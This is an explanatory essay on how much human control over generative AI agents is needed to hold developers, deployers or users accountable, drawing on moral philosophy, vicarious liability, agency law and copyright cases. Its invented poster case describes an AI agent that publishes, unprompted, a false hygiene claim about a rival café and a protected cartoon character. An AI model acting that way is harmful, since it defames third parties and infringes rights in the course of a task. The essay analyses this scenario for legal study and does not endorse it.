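# How much human control over a generative AI system is enough to hold someone accountable

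## What is control over a generative system, and why would accountability depend on it?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images, code or other content in response to an instruction. People shape its output by training it, setting it up for a particular use, writing the instructions and watching it at work. Many of these systems now also act, by running programs, sending messages or publishing posts, and they may take dozens of steps between one human instruction and the next. If one of those steps harms somebody, moral and legal judgments about who must answer for it tend to depend on who had control. But "control" covers several powers, and a person can have one without the others.

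### How a prompt becomes an output

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote down. A generative model instead learns the structure of a body of data and can then produce new samples that resemble it (Klenk, 2025, *The Ethics of Generative AI*). A text model learns mostly by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast amount of text. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. Further training pushes the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Nobody ever writes down what the model will produce for a given prompt, the instruction a user gives it for a particular task.

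When the prompt arrives, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. If the text so far is "The best iced coffee in" and the probabilities are 60% for "town", 30% for "the" and 10% for "Leeds", most draws give "town", but about one in ten gives "Leeds".

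A setting called temperature determines how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which raises "Town" from 60% to about 78% and lowers "Leeds" from 10% to about 2%.

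Small chances of picking a less likely token add up over a long text. If the most likely token had a 95% probability at each of 100 steps, random sampling would pick it every time in only about six of every thousand texts. Whoever runs the model can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token. The same prompt will then give much the same text each time, but the user still cannot tell beforehand what that text will be. Many image models instead start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. In both cases, the prompt changes which outputs are likely, but the user sees the actual output only after it is generated.

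Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an AI agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The model generates a plan and a request to use a tool, for example a web search. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates the next step. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or somebody interrupts. Later steps therefore depend partly on web pages and error messages that no one had in mind when the user wrote the prompt.

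### Who acts on the system

The developer is the organisation that trains a model. The deployer is the organisation that configures the model and uses it or offers it to others. Configuration covers the standing choices made before use: a system prompt (instructions that apply to every task), fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples), an agent's tools and permissions, and filters and limits. The user gives the system its task. Oversight means watching the system in use with the power to approve, correct or stop it. The user, the deployer's staff or, more rarely, the developer may do this.

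One organisation can fill several of these roles, as when a laboratory offers a chatbot built on its own model. When different organisations fill them, each sees only part of what happens. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it could not reliably link the separate requests of a customer's agent into one session, so the developer may see single steps but not the task they belong to. Klenk notes that when people rely on such systems, it can become unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

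An invented example, the poster case, involves all of these people. A café owner, the user, tells an AI agent to make a summer campaign and post it online. A marketing firm, the deployer, built the agent on a model made by a laboratory, the developer. One of the firm's employees can watch the agent on a dashboard and stop it with a button. Overnight, the agent publishes a poster that shows a protected cartoon character and falsely states that a rival café failed its last hygiene inspection. The owner's prompt mentioned neither the character nor the rival. The poster harms both the rival café and the company that owns the character.

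*AI agents are reshaping the business of marketing* (Daftari, 2026) reported in November that companies use agents to plan campaigns, create content and analyse performance. The best figures on how much people leave to agents come from programming. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Experts left more to the agent than novices did, with a typical prompt setting off about twelve actions for an expert and about five for a novice. These figures rely on a model's classification of the transcripts and may not hold for marketing.

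Agents can also finish increasingly long tasks alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new measurements, published in November for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week measures a task's difficulty by the time a person would need, not how long the software runs unattended. A summer campaign for one café is well within that length.

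### Responsibility, liability and accountability

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and an act that makes praise or blame fitting. It differs from causation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* shows with the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. The person caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame if they had no reason to expect it. The café owner may likewise want to say that the prompt caused the output but that they are not to blame, because they had no reason to expect it.

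In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a professional body or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an organisation as well as an individual, which matters here because two of the parties in the poster case are organisations. Bovens was describing practices, and the wrong person can be held accountable in practice. The moral question is who is rightly called on to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, whether blame, compensation or sanction. Liability is the part of accountability that a court can enforce.

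These can occur separately in the poster case. A court might order the marketing firm to pay the rival café even if no one at the firm did anything blameworthy. The owner's customers might expect an apology that no court would order.

Control matters to accountability because being called to account is a burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between attributing an act to someone, as an expression of their values, and holding them accountable for it. Holding someone accountable means making demands on them and treating them adversely if they fail to meet those demands. This raises a question of fairness that attribution alone does not, because it seems unfair to treat people adversely for what they could do nothing about.

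### The control condition and its limits

The idea that accountability depends on control is very old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle held that an act deserves praise or blame only if it originates in the person and it was up to that person whether to do it. The modern version, called the Control Principle, is that people can be morally assessed only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) supports this principle with the example of a woman who steps on your toes. Your annoyance fades once you learn that somebody pushed her.

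Applied strictly, however, the principle excuses too much. Two equally conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked, the brakes fail, and only one driver hits a child who happens to be in the road. Most people judge that driver more harshly, though the child's presence was pure luck. Parts of American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, also treat a careless person who does harm differently from one who does none. A random draw inside a generative model produces the same kind of luck. Two café owners could send the same prompt to the same agent on the same night, and only one might get the cartoon character.

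If control meant control over every factor that contributed to the result, nobody could be held accountable, including both owners, because character and circumstances are also partly luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, who raised this problem, thought it had no solution. Anyone who wants to keep both the control condition and the practice of holding people accountable needs a less demanding notion of control.

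John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed an account of control in 1998 that they called guidance control. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, contrasts it with regulative control, which a person has if they could have chosen and done otherwise. Guidance control concerns only how the act actually came about. A thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt motivates the distinction. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones does it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that Black can be certain of Jones's choice only if something already determines it, and that those who think determinism rules out responsibility will then deny that Jones is responsible.

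A person has guidance control over an act if the "mechanism", the process that leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation, meets two conditions.

- The mechanism is the person's own. On Fischer's account people make it their own as they grow up and come to believe that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those choices.
- The mechanism responds to reasons. It need not respond to every good reason, but it has to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, moral reasons among them, so that if one reason is enough to change course, a stronger one is too. Hypnosis fails here, because a hypnotised person would do the same thing whatever reasons there were.

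Knowledge is a separate requirement, which Fischer leaves outside this account. The person who flipped the switch lacked knowledge.

The café owner's decision to use an agent easily meets both conditions. It is harder to say whether the poster does, because it came from learned probabilities, a series of random draws and whatever the agent found online, not from the owner's own deliberation. One can argue that someone who knowingly adopts a tool also adopts its workings, much as people answer for their habits. But Fischer and Ravizza's idea of ownership concerns how people view their own choices, and the owner may not know which reasons the agent's output would respond to. If the prompt had said that the character was protected, the agent might or might not have left it out. Some critics of Fischer and Ravizza already object to looking at the powers of mechanisms instead of the powers of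 persons, and the objection is stronger when the mechanism runs on a laboratory's servers. Even so, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven built on guidance control to develop a standard of "meaningful human control" for autonomous weapons, with two conditions called tracking and tracing, as Liu and Xu (2025) recount in *Human-controllable AI*.

### Five things called control

Much disagreement about who controlled a system comes from people using the word for different powers. At least five are in use.

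- Causing the outcome. The laboratory's training, the firm's configuration and the owner's prompt all contributed to the poster.
- Being able to steer the system towards one result or another. The owner could have written a fuller prompt, and the firm could have written a different system prompt.
- Being able to stop it. The employee with the button had this power, without any say in what the poster would show.
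- Having the right to steer or stop it, through a contract, a job or ownership, whether or not anyone uses that right. The laboratory's terms might let it cut off the firm's access, although it never saw the poster.
- Having bounded in advance what can happen. The firm could have limited the agent to a library of licensed pictures, or blocked all posting until a person had approved the poster.

The stop button gives the employee something close to regulative control, because pressing it could have changed what happened that night. Guidance control does not require a stop button. On that view, someone who launches an agent for their own reasons is not excused merely because nothing could halt it afterwards. If the employee left the button alone, the question is whether they are responsible for an omission. Fischer extends guidance control to omissions, but a court would also want to know whether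 pressing the button was the employee's job.

The legal and military tests of control use different items from this list. Courts deciding whether an employer must pay for an employee's wrong look chiefly at the right to direct the work. In copyright disputes over what a service's customers do, courts give more weight to the service's power to stop them and its own contribution to the infringement. Proposals on autonomous weapons rely heavily on limits that people set beforehand. The same firm, with the same agent and poster, could therefore have enough control under one test and too little under another.

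## When does the law make one party answer for what another does?

A shop's driver runs a red light on a delivery round and injures a pedestrian. The driver is liable for careless driving. The shop is liable too, even if it chose a good driver and could not have prevented the mistake. This is vicarious liability, in which one party answers for another's wrong because of their relationship, even though it did nothing wrong itself. Courts have long used control to decide which relationships create this liability, so the doctrine is an obvious place to look for a threshold of how much control over an AI system is enough.

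Its basis is less settled than its use. In 1965 the British judge Lord Pearce said that it had grown from "social convenience and rough justice" and not from any clear principle, a remark that Quarterly Medical Law Review's *The Supreme Court Examine Vicarious Liability for Rape* (2023) found still apt. A claimant has to prove three things:

- Somebody other than the defendant committed a tort, which is a civil wrong such as negligence or defamation.
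- That person stood in the right kind of relation to the defendant, usually as an employee.
- The wrong had a close enough link with the work.

If one of these is missing, the defendant may still be liable for its own carelessness. H2O, a library of open law casebooks, gives the example of hiring someone to deliver a pizza while knowing that they always drive blindfolded. The person who hired the driver is liable for the crash because the hiring itself was negligent. Most disputes about AI depend on whether the defendant is answering for its own fault or for someone else's.

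### The right to control the work

American courts draw on the Restatements of Agency, the American Law Institute's summaries of the rules it finds in case law. Section 220 of the second Restatement (1958), reprinted in H2O's *Vicarious Liability*, defines a servant (the old word for an employee) as someone who works in another's affairs and whose physical conduct in that work is subject to the other's "control or right to control". The third Restatement (2006) refers to the right to control the manner and means of the work.

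The right to control how someone works counts as control even if nobody uses it. Suppose a bakery never told its driver which road to take or how fast to go, but was entitled to. That strongly suggests the driver was an employee, which would make the bakery liable for the driver's carelessness. If only actual orders counted, an employer could escape liability by not supervising its workers.

An independent contractor, by contrast, agrees to produce a result. The H2O casebook describes an electrician who comes to fix a shop's lights, sets their own hours and fees, and does the job as they see fit with their own tools. The shop can choose which lights need fixing but has no right to direct how the electrician fixes them. If the electrician carelessly injures a passer-by, the shop ordinarily isn't vicariously liable.

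Firms often label their workers contractors, so courts look behind the label. Section 220 lists matters for them to weigh, and no single one settles the question:

- how much say the agreement gives the hirer over the details of the work;
- whether the worker runs a distinct business, how much skill the work takes, and whether people in that trade usually work under direction;
- who supplies the tools and the workplace;
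- how long the work lasts, and whether pay goes by the hour or by the job;
- whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business;
- what relation the two sides believed they were creating.

Whether an act falls within an employee's job also depends on control. Under section 7.07 of the third Restatement, employees act within the scope of employment when they do work that the employer assigned or when their conduct is subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they take an independent course of action that they do not mean to serve the employer. The bakery is liable for a crash on the delivery round but probably not for one that happens when the driver borrows the van for a weekend away.

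A principal, the person for whom a legal agent acts, is also liable for a tort by a legal agent who is not an employee if the agent acted with actual authority or the principal later ratified the tort. Under the definitions in H2O's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, legal agents have actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has conveyed to them, that the principal wants them to act that way. They have apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that they are authorised because of the principal's own words or conduct. Apparent authority can make a principal liable for torts that consist of speaking on the principal's behalf, such as defamation.

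### Control as one factor among several

English judges once relied on control in much the same way, but the test worked poorly for skilled work, since a hospital can hardly tell its surgeon how to cut. In a 2012 case about abuse by teachers from a Catholic order, Lord Phillips listed five reasons why it is usually fair to make an employer pay: the employer is more likely than the worker to have the means or the insurance, the worker was acting on its behalf, the work was probably part of its business, it created the risk by employing the worker, and it had some degree of control over the worker. He added that control nowadays means an employer can direct what employees do, not how they do it.

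That shift matters for generative systems. In Anthropic's figures on programming, people made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the decisions about how to do it to the software. Someone who works this way falls well short of directing the manner and means of the work but does direct what the work is.

The English courts have since set an outer limit on vicarious liability. Barclays Bank had sent job applicants for medical examinations to a self-employed doctor, Dr Bates, whom many of them accused of sexual assault. Redmond and Cross (2020), in *Vicarious Liability for the Torts of an Independent Contractor*, explain that two Supreme Court decisions of 2016 had raised doubts about whether the exemption for independent contractors survived. In 2020 the court held unanimously that it did. The bank had arranged the examinations and chosen the questions on the form, but Dr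 Bates was in business on his own account, taking a fee for each report and free to refuse work. The bank was therefore not liable for how he behaved during the examinations.

In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), the UK Supreme Court restated the test for vicarious liability in two stages. A Jehovah's Witness elder had raped a member of his congregation, and a trial judge had held the organisation vicariously liable and awarded her £62,000. At the first stage, the Supreme Court asked whether the relationship was one of employment or "akin to employment". It found that the relationship was akin to employment because the organisation assigned the elder his work, the work served its aims, it could appoint and remove him, and he had a place in a hierarchy. The court did not list a power to direct how he did the work, although the hierarchy and the power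 of removal come close to one.

The claim failed at stage two, where the court asked whether the wrong was so closely connected with the elder's authorised activities that it could fairly be treated as done in the course of them. He was not acting as an elder at the time and was mainly abusing a close friendship. His role explained why the friendship had continued, and so why the victim was there, but that causal link was not enough.

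### Why make anyone pay for another's wrong?

Judges give several reasons for vicarious liability, and each would limit it differently. The argument from control is that whoever can direct the work can prevent the harm. That explains why liability follows the right to give orders, but not why an employer who took every precaution is still liable.

The argument from enterprise risk fits that outcome better. A business that sets people to work makes some wrongs more or less inevitable, and their cost belongs among its expenses, like the cost of broken machinery. California follows this reasoning. Justia's *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment*, a standard jury instruction, records that an employer can now be liable even if the employee was not trying to serve it. The wrong has to be a generally foreseeable consequence of the activity, which means it was not so startling that treating the loss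 as a cost of the business would be unfair. Unlike in negligence, it need not have been likely enough for a careful employer to guard against it. The objection is that this reasoning has no obvious limit, because a firm that hires contractors also creates risks.

The argument that whoever takes the profit should bear the losses has the same difficulty, since clients also profit from their contractors' work. Claimants sue employers more readily than drivers because employers are better able to pay, but in BXB the Supreme Court refused to treat ability to pay as a reason to extend liability. The court used enterprise risk only as a final check in hard cases.

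The choice of justification matters a good deal once software does the work, because the argument from control weakens as the software makes more decisions by itself. The arguments from enterprise risk and benefit do not weaken in this way. A firm that lets an AI agent publish overnight creates the risk and earns the fee whether or not it could have steered a particular poster.

### The missing wrongdoer

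All of this assumes that somebody committed a wrong. Software cannot commit one, because the law imposes duties only on people and organisations. *Law-Following AI* notes that even rules meant to protect animals work by giving duties to humans.

In a legal statement of July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and academics, concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system under English law. According to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce reasoned that vicarious liability is liability for another legal person who is liable in their own right, and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. There is also an exception for duties that the law does not allow anyone to delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely.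 The hospital would probably be liable for harm done by an AI system even if its decision to use the system was not negligent. The statement does not bind courts, but it is the fullest official account so far.

Making the software a legal person would give the law a wrongdoer to hold liable, but not necessarily one able to pay. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, temple idols and rivers that are legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) likewise prefer rules that attribute an AI system's conduct to people. Three ways of doing that have support, and they differ in what a victim must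 prove.

### The system as a tool

The simplest view is that a person who uses a program acts through it, so no second wrongdoer is needed. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes a comment in the third Restatement that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The comment qualifies this with "at present", which Kolt reads as leaving room for a different rule as the technology advances.

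The best-known ruling of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could apply for a refund within 90 days of the ticket being issued. A linked page on the same site ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the refund.

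Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

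The tribunal found the airline liable for its own negligent misrepresentation, not vicariously liable, because it had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada had offered no information about how it built or tested the chatbot, and the tribunal did not examine this. It found the contradiction between two parts of the airline's site sufficient. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and this one concerned a company's statements to its own customer, where a duty of care is easy to establish.

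The tool view is simple and doesn't let people escape responsibility by blaming the machine. But a person who uses a tool normally pays for harm only if they used it carelessly or if a special rule makes them liable without fault, so the victim of an unforeseeable accident can be left without compensation. The UK taskforce accepted this limit. As quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on the system's capabilities, its autonomy, and the supervision it received or should have received.

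The tool view also leaves open whose tool the machine was. Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) treats anyone who helped develop a machine and shape its decisions as potentially responsible, because the machine is only an instrument. Vladeck doubted that this approach would still work for fully autonomous machines.

### The system as a legal agent

The second way is to treat an AI agent the way the law treats a human agent. Defenders of this approach point out that human agents also have discretion and sometimes do things nobody told them to do. Kolt quotes Matthew Scherer as saying that agency law already allows for this, even when agents act directly against instructions. If a court counted the software as an employee, it could ask whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a tort. If so, the employer would be liable no matter how careful it had been, which would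 close the gap that the tool view leaves.

Agency law is hard to apply to AI systems because it defines agency as a relationship between two people. One agrees that the other will act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other consents. A program cannot consent, owe loyalty or pay damages. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticizes some legal scholars for applying a "duck test", which treats software as a legal agent if it looks and acts like one. A possible compromise, which Kolt attributes to Samir Chopra and Laurence White, is to treat agency as a spectrum, with a stronger case for applying agency law to more autonomous systems.

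An unused right to control is enough for liability, so an operator who could have restricted an AI agent's tools and chose not to would still be liable. This weakens Matthew Oliver's objection, quoted by Kolt, that if liability depends on the degree of control, operators could avoid it "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". The objection still holds where the operator has given up the power to control altogether, by running a system that it can neither alter nor stop. Simon Chesterman also objects that principals do not answer for acts beyond an agent's authority, and that the hard AI cases involve such acts.

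Kolt uses agency law as a lens and does not claim that it applies directly. To decide who should be liable, he proposes looking at each party's ability to prevent the harm beforehand and its resources to repair it afterwards. Access to safety tests and the power to change the system's design would count towards the ability to prevent harm. To decide when liability should arise, he finds section 7.05 of the third Restatement the more useful model. It makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent, so it covers much more than their conduct during the task.

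He is less comfortable with its limit to foreseeable harm because these systems are so unpredictable. He also notes that if the rule holding specialists to a higher standard applied to AI agents, large developers might avoid building specialised ones, and less capable companies would build them instead.

Contract law has used the phrase "electronic agent" for decades without settling any of this. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract between the parties. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes Connecticut's version, under which this holds "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. If a café's ordering program and a printer's sales program agree on an order for 500 flyers,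 the contract binds both businesses even if all their staff were asleep.

The act treats an electronic agent as a means by which a person makes a deal, which is the tool view. Despite its name, the program is not a legal agent, because it does not consent to anything. Courts do not have to ask how closely anyone controlled it. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law and gives no remedy to outsiders whom the program harms.

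In the American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is a company. Derek Mobley and other job applicants claim that Workday's screening software discriminated against them by race, age or disability. Workday replied that it only sells software to employers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarises an order in which a federal court in California rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. The court let the case continue on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent, because the customers had plausibly handed it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 the court allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join the age claim.

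The latest ruling, of 22 June 2026, went further on California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday would be directly liable for its own part in its customers' hiring decisions, whether or not the customers are liable. The court was ruling on whether the claims could proceed, and nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated.

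Vicarious liability would make the employers answer for what Workday did. Here Workday, as their agent, may have to answer for itself because it took over a decision that belonged to the employers. A software supplier can therefore be answerable because it had power over the outcome, even if no customer directed its work.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, both of Yale Law School, keep the comparison with agency but propose objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do, regardless of what anyone had in mind. Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so replacing a person with a program might remove liability under those rules. Under the proposal, the people who design, train and use the program would have to meet the objective standards.

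Ayres and Balkin's main reason is that subjective standards exist to protect people. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. Courts require this proof because people who feared being sued for honest mistakes would stay silent. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be deterred from speaking by fear, so applying a subjective standard to it would have little benefit to weigh against the harm. They conclude that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

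Their example is a false list of crimes that a language model attributes to a real person. The designer must take reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering and testing, and a warning to users does not excuse a careless design. Users who publish the result must take reasonable care in writing the prompt and in deciding whether to publish. Because language models are known to make up such claims, users cannot trust the output without checking it, although that could change if made-up claims became rare.

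This approach is the easiest of the three to fit into existing law, since courts apply reasonableness every day. It also spreads the duty over everyone with some influence, instead of looking for one controller. But it does not fully achieve its central principle. If a human employee carelessly publishes a false accusation, the employer is liable even without any fault of its own. If a program publishes one, Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, so the victim has to show that some person was careless in designing or using it. This makes the claim harder to prove than if a human employee had published the accusation, unless a court asks how a reasonable human in the program's place would have behaved.

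*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes the idea of a "reasonable robot" as among the changes the law would need before AI agents could have legal duties. It also warns that vast numbers of AI agents might make small decisions that are each harmless but together cause serious damage. A standard that judges one act at a time would miss that damage.

### The test applied to the poster

The poster's false claim that a rival café failed its hygiene inspection may be defamatory. The cartoon character may infringe copyright, which has its own test for vicarious liability.

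If a designer at the marketing firm had carelessly written the claim, the rival would have a simple case, because the firm is liable for an employee's carelessness in assigned work. Since an AI agent wrote it, the rival has to look for an employee who was at fault, and the only obvious candidate is the one with the dashboard. If that employee was assigned to watch the agent that night and carelessly let the poster through, the firm is liable. If nobody was on duty, no employee did anything wrong, and the rival has to show that the firm itself was negligent. Letting software publish statements about other businesses overnight with no check would be good evidence of that.

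If a court treated the AI agent as an employee, the firm would most likely be its employer. The firm wrote the system prompt, chose the tools and permissions, and could halt the work, and running campaigns is its regular business. The right to intervene is enough, even though nobody at the firm intervened that night.

The café owner's case is different because the firm brings its own tools and expertise and, if it serves other clients on similar terms, looks like an independent contractor. The owner's power to write a fuller prompt resembles the bank's choice of questions for Dr Bates. In England, the firm's status as an independent contractor would rule out vicarious liability for its wrongs. In the United States, the owner could still be liable under the rules on authority. The owner gave no actual authority for false claims, since nothing the owner wrote suggested wanting them. But if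 the poster appeared on the café's own account, readers could reasonably believe the café was speaking, because the owner had let the firm post there. If the firm committed defamation, the owner might then be liable too. An owner who learned of the claim and adopted it could also have ratified it.

The owner and the firm may also be liable as publishers in their own right. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UK taskforce suggests that a publisher is anyone who participated in or authorised the publication. Deliberately using AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business makes a party more likely to count as one. The firm fits this description closely, and the owner fits it fairly well.

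The laboratory did the most of the three to determine how the model behaves, but the right-to-control test gives the weakest case against it. The firm buys a service from the laboratory rather than working for it. Terms that let the laboratory cut off access do not let it direct a campaign. Even if a court treated the AI agent as the laboratory's employee on loan to the firm, it would ask who had the right to control the act that did the harm, which again points to the firm.

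A claim against the laboratory would therefore rest on its own negligence or on product liability. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. But language models are known to make false statements about real people and businesses, so the laboratory would struggle to argue that this one was unforeseeable. The rival would still have to prove that a reasonable developer would have done more to prevent it.

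## How much control makes a provider liable for infringement by its users?

The cartoon character on the café's poster is a matter for copyright law, where American courts hold people liable for others' acts well beyond the employment relationship. Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, adapt, perform and distribute it. Anyone who does one of these things without permission is a direct infringer and may owe between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The Copyright Act does not lay down when somebody else must answer for the direct infringer. Courts developed those rules themselves, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, and they recognise two forms of secondary liability:

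- Vicarious infringement applies to a party that has the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it. The party need not know about the infringement.
- Contributory infringement applies to a party that meant others to infringe and encouraged or equipped them to do so.

The defendant is usually the provider of a product or service. For a generative system, that can be the developer, the deployer or both.

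### The ability to supervise

Vicarious infringement grew out of an employer's liability for its employees, but it now applies outside employment too. In *Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. v. H. L. Green Co.* (1963), a chain of department stores let another company run its record counters, and that company sold bootleg records. Under the licence, the record seller had to follow the chain's rules, and the chain could dismiss the seller's staff. The chain also took 10% or 12% of the sales. The court held the chain liable without proof that it knew about the bootlegs.

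*Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996) extended this to the operator of a California swap meet where independent vendors sold counterfeit recordings from rented stalls. The court reasoned that the operator had the ability to supervise vendors because it could throw out any of them for any reason and controlled which customers came in.

Napster's software let people copy music from one another's computers. The company stored no music, only an index of file names. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that Napster could search this index for infringing recordings and bar the users who shared them. Napster was therefore liable if it failed to do so, as Ochoa (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. Its duty went only as far as its system allowed, so it had to check the file names but not the contents of the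 files, which it could not read.

In two 2007 cases, the Ninth Circuit found that companies had too little control over infringing websites. Perfect 10, a publisher of nude photographs, complained that Google's image search led people to websites that had copied its pictures. Google could remove its links and stop placing advertisements on those sites, but the sites would still have shown the pictures. Google also had no practical way to check every image on the web, and the court concluded that it lacked the ability to supervise. Perfect 10 also sued Visa and other companies that processed card payments for such sites. Withdrawing card payments would have hurt the sites badly, but two of the three judges held that financial pressure was not control, because the card companies could not take down the photographs.

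In these rulings, the courts looked for a power to stop the infringement where it happens, but it is less certain how much power is enough. Ochoa writes that most courts accept the ability to cut off a user's access as enough. A federal court took a narrower view when music publishers sued X, formerly Twitter, over songs in users' posts. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. X Corp* (2024), the court held that X's oversight of its users did not make them its agents or employees, and that X was not liable merely because it kept serving users who infringed. A 1998 statute that shields websites from liability for their users' uploads also refers to a "right and ability to control", which courts interpret as requiring something more than the power to remove material.

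The defendant must also profit directly from the infringement. Cox Communications, an American internet provider, charged its subscribers a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. The Fourth Circuit held that it was not vicariously liable for their illegal music sharing, because it would have earned the same fees if they had all stopped. The swap meet's vendors also paid a fixed rent, but shoppers came for cheap counterfeits, and the operator earned money from their admission, parking and food. The question is therefore whether infringement attracts customers, and the method of payment is only evidence of that. The record companies asked the Supreme Court to accept a looser link between profit and infringement, but in June 2025 it declined to hear their case.

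This standard is broader than the right-to-control test in employment cases. The defendant doesn't have to direct how anyone works, and the infringer's independence is no defence. When Congress wrote the 1976 Copyright Act, a House committee rejected an amendment that would have protected the owners of premises where independent contractors infringe.

### Intent instead of control

The film studios Universal and Disney argued before the Supreme Court that Sony was liable for infringement by people who recorded television programmes on its Betamax video recorder. In 1984 the Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial non-infringing uses, and that recording a programme to watch it later was one such use. Sony had no dealings with its customers after the sale, so it could not have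 stopped them from infringing.

Lower courts extended liability further when a provider knew more about its users' infringement. Under a 1971 test, a party was liable if it knew of the infringing activity and induced, caused or "materially contributed" to it. Napster lost on this ground as well as on vicarious liability.

Grokster and StreamCast then built file-sharing software without a central index, and neither company could control how people used it once they had installed it. The Ninth Circuit thought Betamax protected them, but in 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against them because they had set out to cause infringement. The Court relied on three kinds of evidence: the companies tried to attract former Napster users, made no attempt to develop filters, and earned more from advertising the more people used the software. It added that the lack of filters would not have been enough on its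 own.

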